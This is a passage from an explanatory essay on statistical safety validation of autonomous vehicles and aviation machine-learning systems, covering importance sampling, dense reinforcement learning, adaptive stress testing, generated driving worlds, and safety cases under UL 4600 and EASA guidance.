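$$p=\int_F P(x)\,dx=\int_F \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x)\,dx\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_i\in F}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)} .$$

The weight $P/Q$ is small for drives that the simulator produces far more often than they occur in reality. Suppose the true crash rate is one in a million, half of the drives from $Q$ end in a crash, and all those crashes have the same weight. That weight must be two in a million, so we only need to estimate the share of simulated drives that crash. This is like estimating how often a fair coin lands heads, and the relative error after $n$ drives is $1/\sqrt{n}$. About 100 drives are enough for a relative error of 10%.

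Ideally the weights would be equal, but in long, busy scenes they can vary enormously. Suppose a variable that has nothing to do with the crash follows a bell curve, and the sampler shifts it by half a standard deviation. This multiplies the number of drives needed by about $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28. These factors multiply across variables, and a ten-second scene has 1,000 variables if ten vehicles each choose an acceleration ten times a second. A sampler that makes all the traffic slightly more aggressive is therefore useless in such a scene, because a few drives with huge weights determine the whole estimate.

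DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a way to limit the weights. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, draws some test cases from a distribution $G$ that targets likely failures and the rest from normal operation:

$$Q(x)=\alpha\,G(x)+(1-\alpha)\,P(x).$$

No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2 if the two parts are equal. Engineers choose $G$ using a statistical model that predicts where safe conditions turn into unsafe ones, and they update the model after each test. DNV tried the method on simulations of one car following another and of a small drone holding its height. In both, it produced tighter upper limits on the failure rate than ordinary random testing.

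The mixture doesn't help much if $G$ leaves out a way of failing. Suppose crashes happen in two unrelated ways, each in one drive per million, and the engineers know about only one of them. They run 10,000 drives, half of them targeted. The chance that the 5,000 untargeted drives include a crash of the unknown kind is 0.5%. So in nearly every such test the engineers would report a crash rate of one in a million, with narrow error bars, when the true rate is twice that. If a test did include an unknown crash, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but nobody repeats the test often enough for that to help much.

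### Dense reinforcement learning

A sampler for traffic should interfere only at the few moments that matter. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a way to train one. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. Here the program controlled the vehicles around the car under test and earned rewards for making the test efficient.

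Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because of the curse of rarity. Feng, Sun and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so they called the method dense. The trained vehicles drove normally most of the time, but at selected moments they were more likely than real drivers to do something dangerous, such as cutting in sharply. The software recorded how much more likely, so the weights could correct for the difference.

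They then drove a real automated car on a highway test track and an urban one, surrounded by virtual traffic. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have. It handled the dimensionality problem impressively, but the experiment mainly tested the car's decisions. The virtual vehicles reached the car's software as data, so the experiment couldn't show whether the car would have recognised a stroller through its sensors. The accuracy of the estimated rates also depended on the model of normal traffic that supplied $P$.

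In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), University of Michigan researchers proposed an independent assessment that includes this kind of testing. The assessment first checks an automated car on basic manoeuvres, then estimates its crash rate in simulated traffic. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of 14 basic scenarios and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A test doesn't need to be very precise to reject such a system, but it would need to be far more precise to compare two versions of a commercial car that already crashes less than people do.

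### Adaptive stress testing

Aviation engineers sometimes want to know the most likely way a system could fail, even if they can't estimate how often it will fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for this purpose (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2015). They used it on ACAS X, which warns pilots of approaching aircraft and recommends a climb or descent.

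The simulator chooses a disturbance $x_t$ at each moment, such as a pilot responding late or the other aircraft turning. A search program looks for the sequence that maximises

$$\sum_t \log P(x_t)$$

among those that end in a near collision, which means that the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose one sequence leads to a near collision through ten disturbances that each have a probability of one in ten, and another through two that each have a probability of one in 100. The first has a probability of one in 10 billion and the second one in 10,000, so the search should return the second. The program learns from the closest distance in each simulated flight, so it improves even before it has found a near collision.

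Engineers can replay a failure the search finds and judge whether it could really happen, which is often more useful than a failure rate. In aviation, they had a reasonable basis for those judgements because MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built statistical models of aircraft encounters from many radar recordings. Researchers have since applied the method to driving, searching for the most likely ways a simulated car could hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. But a search that finds nothing proves little, since the program may have stopped too early, and a list of likely failures doesn't show the combined probability of the thousands of less likely ones.

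### Generated driving worlds

All of these methods need a simulator, and most simulators contain only what programmers have built or cars have recorded. Developers now generate driving scenes with video models too. In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which it adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive worlds. The Waymo model produces matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant, which its cars were unlikely to have recorded.

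This widens the range of possible tests considerably, because a model trained on internet video can draw on footage of many events that no fleet has recorded. But a convincing picture of a flood isn't necessarily accurate. Internet videos contain no lidar data, so the generator has to infer how laser pulses would reflect from deep water or blowing debris. If it infers wrongly, the car may pass the generated test and fail in a real flood, or fail the test for a reason that doesn't exist on the road.

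Waymo's announcement relied on examples rather than measurements of how closely simulated events match real ones. A useful check would be to recreate a known incident, such as the flooded road of April 2026, and run the software version the car was using that day. The simulated car should slow down and drive into the water, as the real one did. If it stops safely instead, the generated scene has left out something that mattered. Engineers would need many such incidents for a fair check, but the events they most want to simulate have the fewest recordings.

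Waymo has also tested its software by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second result is more informative, because software that keeps to the speed limit will not start a crash that was due to speeding. Real crashes are better evidence than invented scenes, but these contain only the kinds of mistake that people make. They don't test for mistakes a human driver wouldn't make, such as driving past a stopped school bus to get out of its way.

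### What the generator leaves out

Every one of these tests explores only situations that its simulator can produce. The total rate of serious failures has two parts,

$$r=r_{\text{inside}}+r_{\text{outside}},$$

and importance sampling reduces the uncertainty only about $r_{\text{inside}}$. Fail2Drive includes printed walls because a researcher thought of them. A video model can suggest things that no engineer would have thought of, but it still has to have learned them from somewhere, and somebody has to decide which of its scenes to run.

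Evidence about the second part, which includes the unseen rate, comes mainly from driving on real roads. Suppose simulation shows convincingly that failures inside the generator's range cause one serious crash per billion miles, and a fleet has driven 271 million miles without a serious crash from outside that range. By the rule of three, the outside rate could still be as high as one per 90 million miles, 11 times the rate found in simulation. More simulation of the same kind would not lower that limit.

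### Safety cases

Since no test can eliminate this remainder, some standards call for companies to argue why it is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard for automated products that Koopman did much to write, sets out what a safety case should cover. It calls for the company to state its assumptions, consider hazards it may have missed, and have independent assessors examine the argument. It doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

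The company also has to keep checking the argument after the cars are on the road. Suppose it claims that its cars enter closed lanes less than once in 10 million miles. Under UL 4600, it would have to track a safety performance indicator for that claim, a measurement that can show the claim to be false. Three entries in a week of 4 million miles would be very unlikely if the claim were true, so the company would have to find out which part of its argument had failed, even if nobody was hurt. This is a sensible way to handle the unknown hazards described in ISO 21448, because the company treats a surprise as evidence about the whole argument as well as a bug to fix. But indicators cover only the claims that somebody thought to measure, and a company under commercial pressure may write a persuasive case for a system that isn't ready.

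Waymo uses a safety case to decide when a release is ready, and its stated goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk". It uses its crash statistics to check that process after release, rather than as the standard for being safe enough. This seems right, because the statistics would be slow to reveal a new fault.

European aviation guidance puts more weight on containing the learned component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist a human or work alongside one. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data cover them, and monitor in flight whether the aircraft has left them. It also accepts that developers may be unable to explain a model's behaviour fully, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as a conventional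 system that supervises the model and can take over.

An independent backup can greatly reduce how reliable the model has to be. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the backup misses one such failure in 10,000, the combination fails once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's objection still applies, because the multiplication works only if the two fail independently. A backup that measures distance by radar may fail almost independently of a camera model, but a second camera model trained on the same recordings probably won't.
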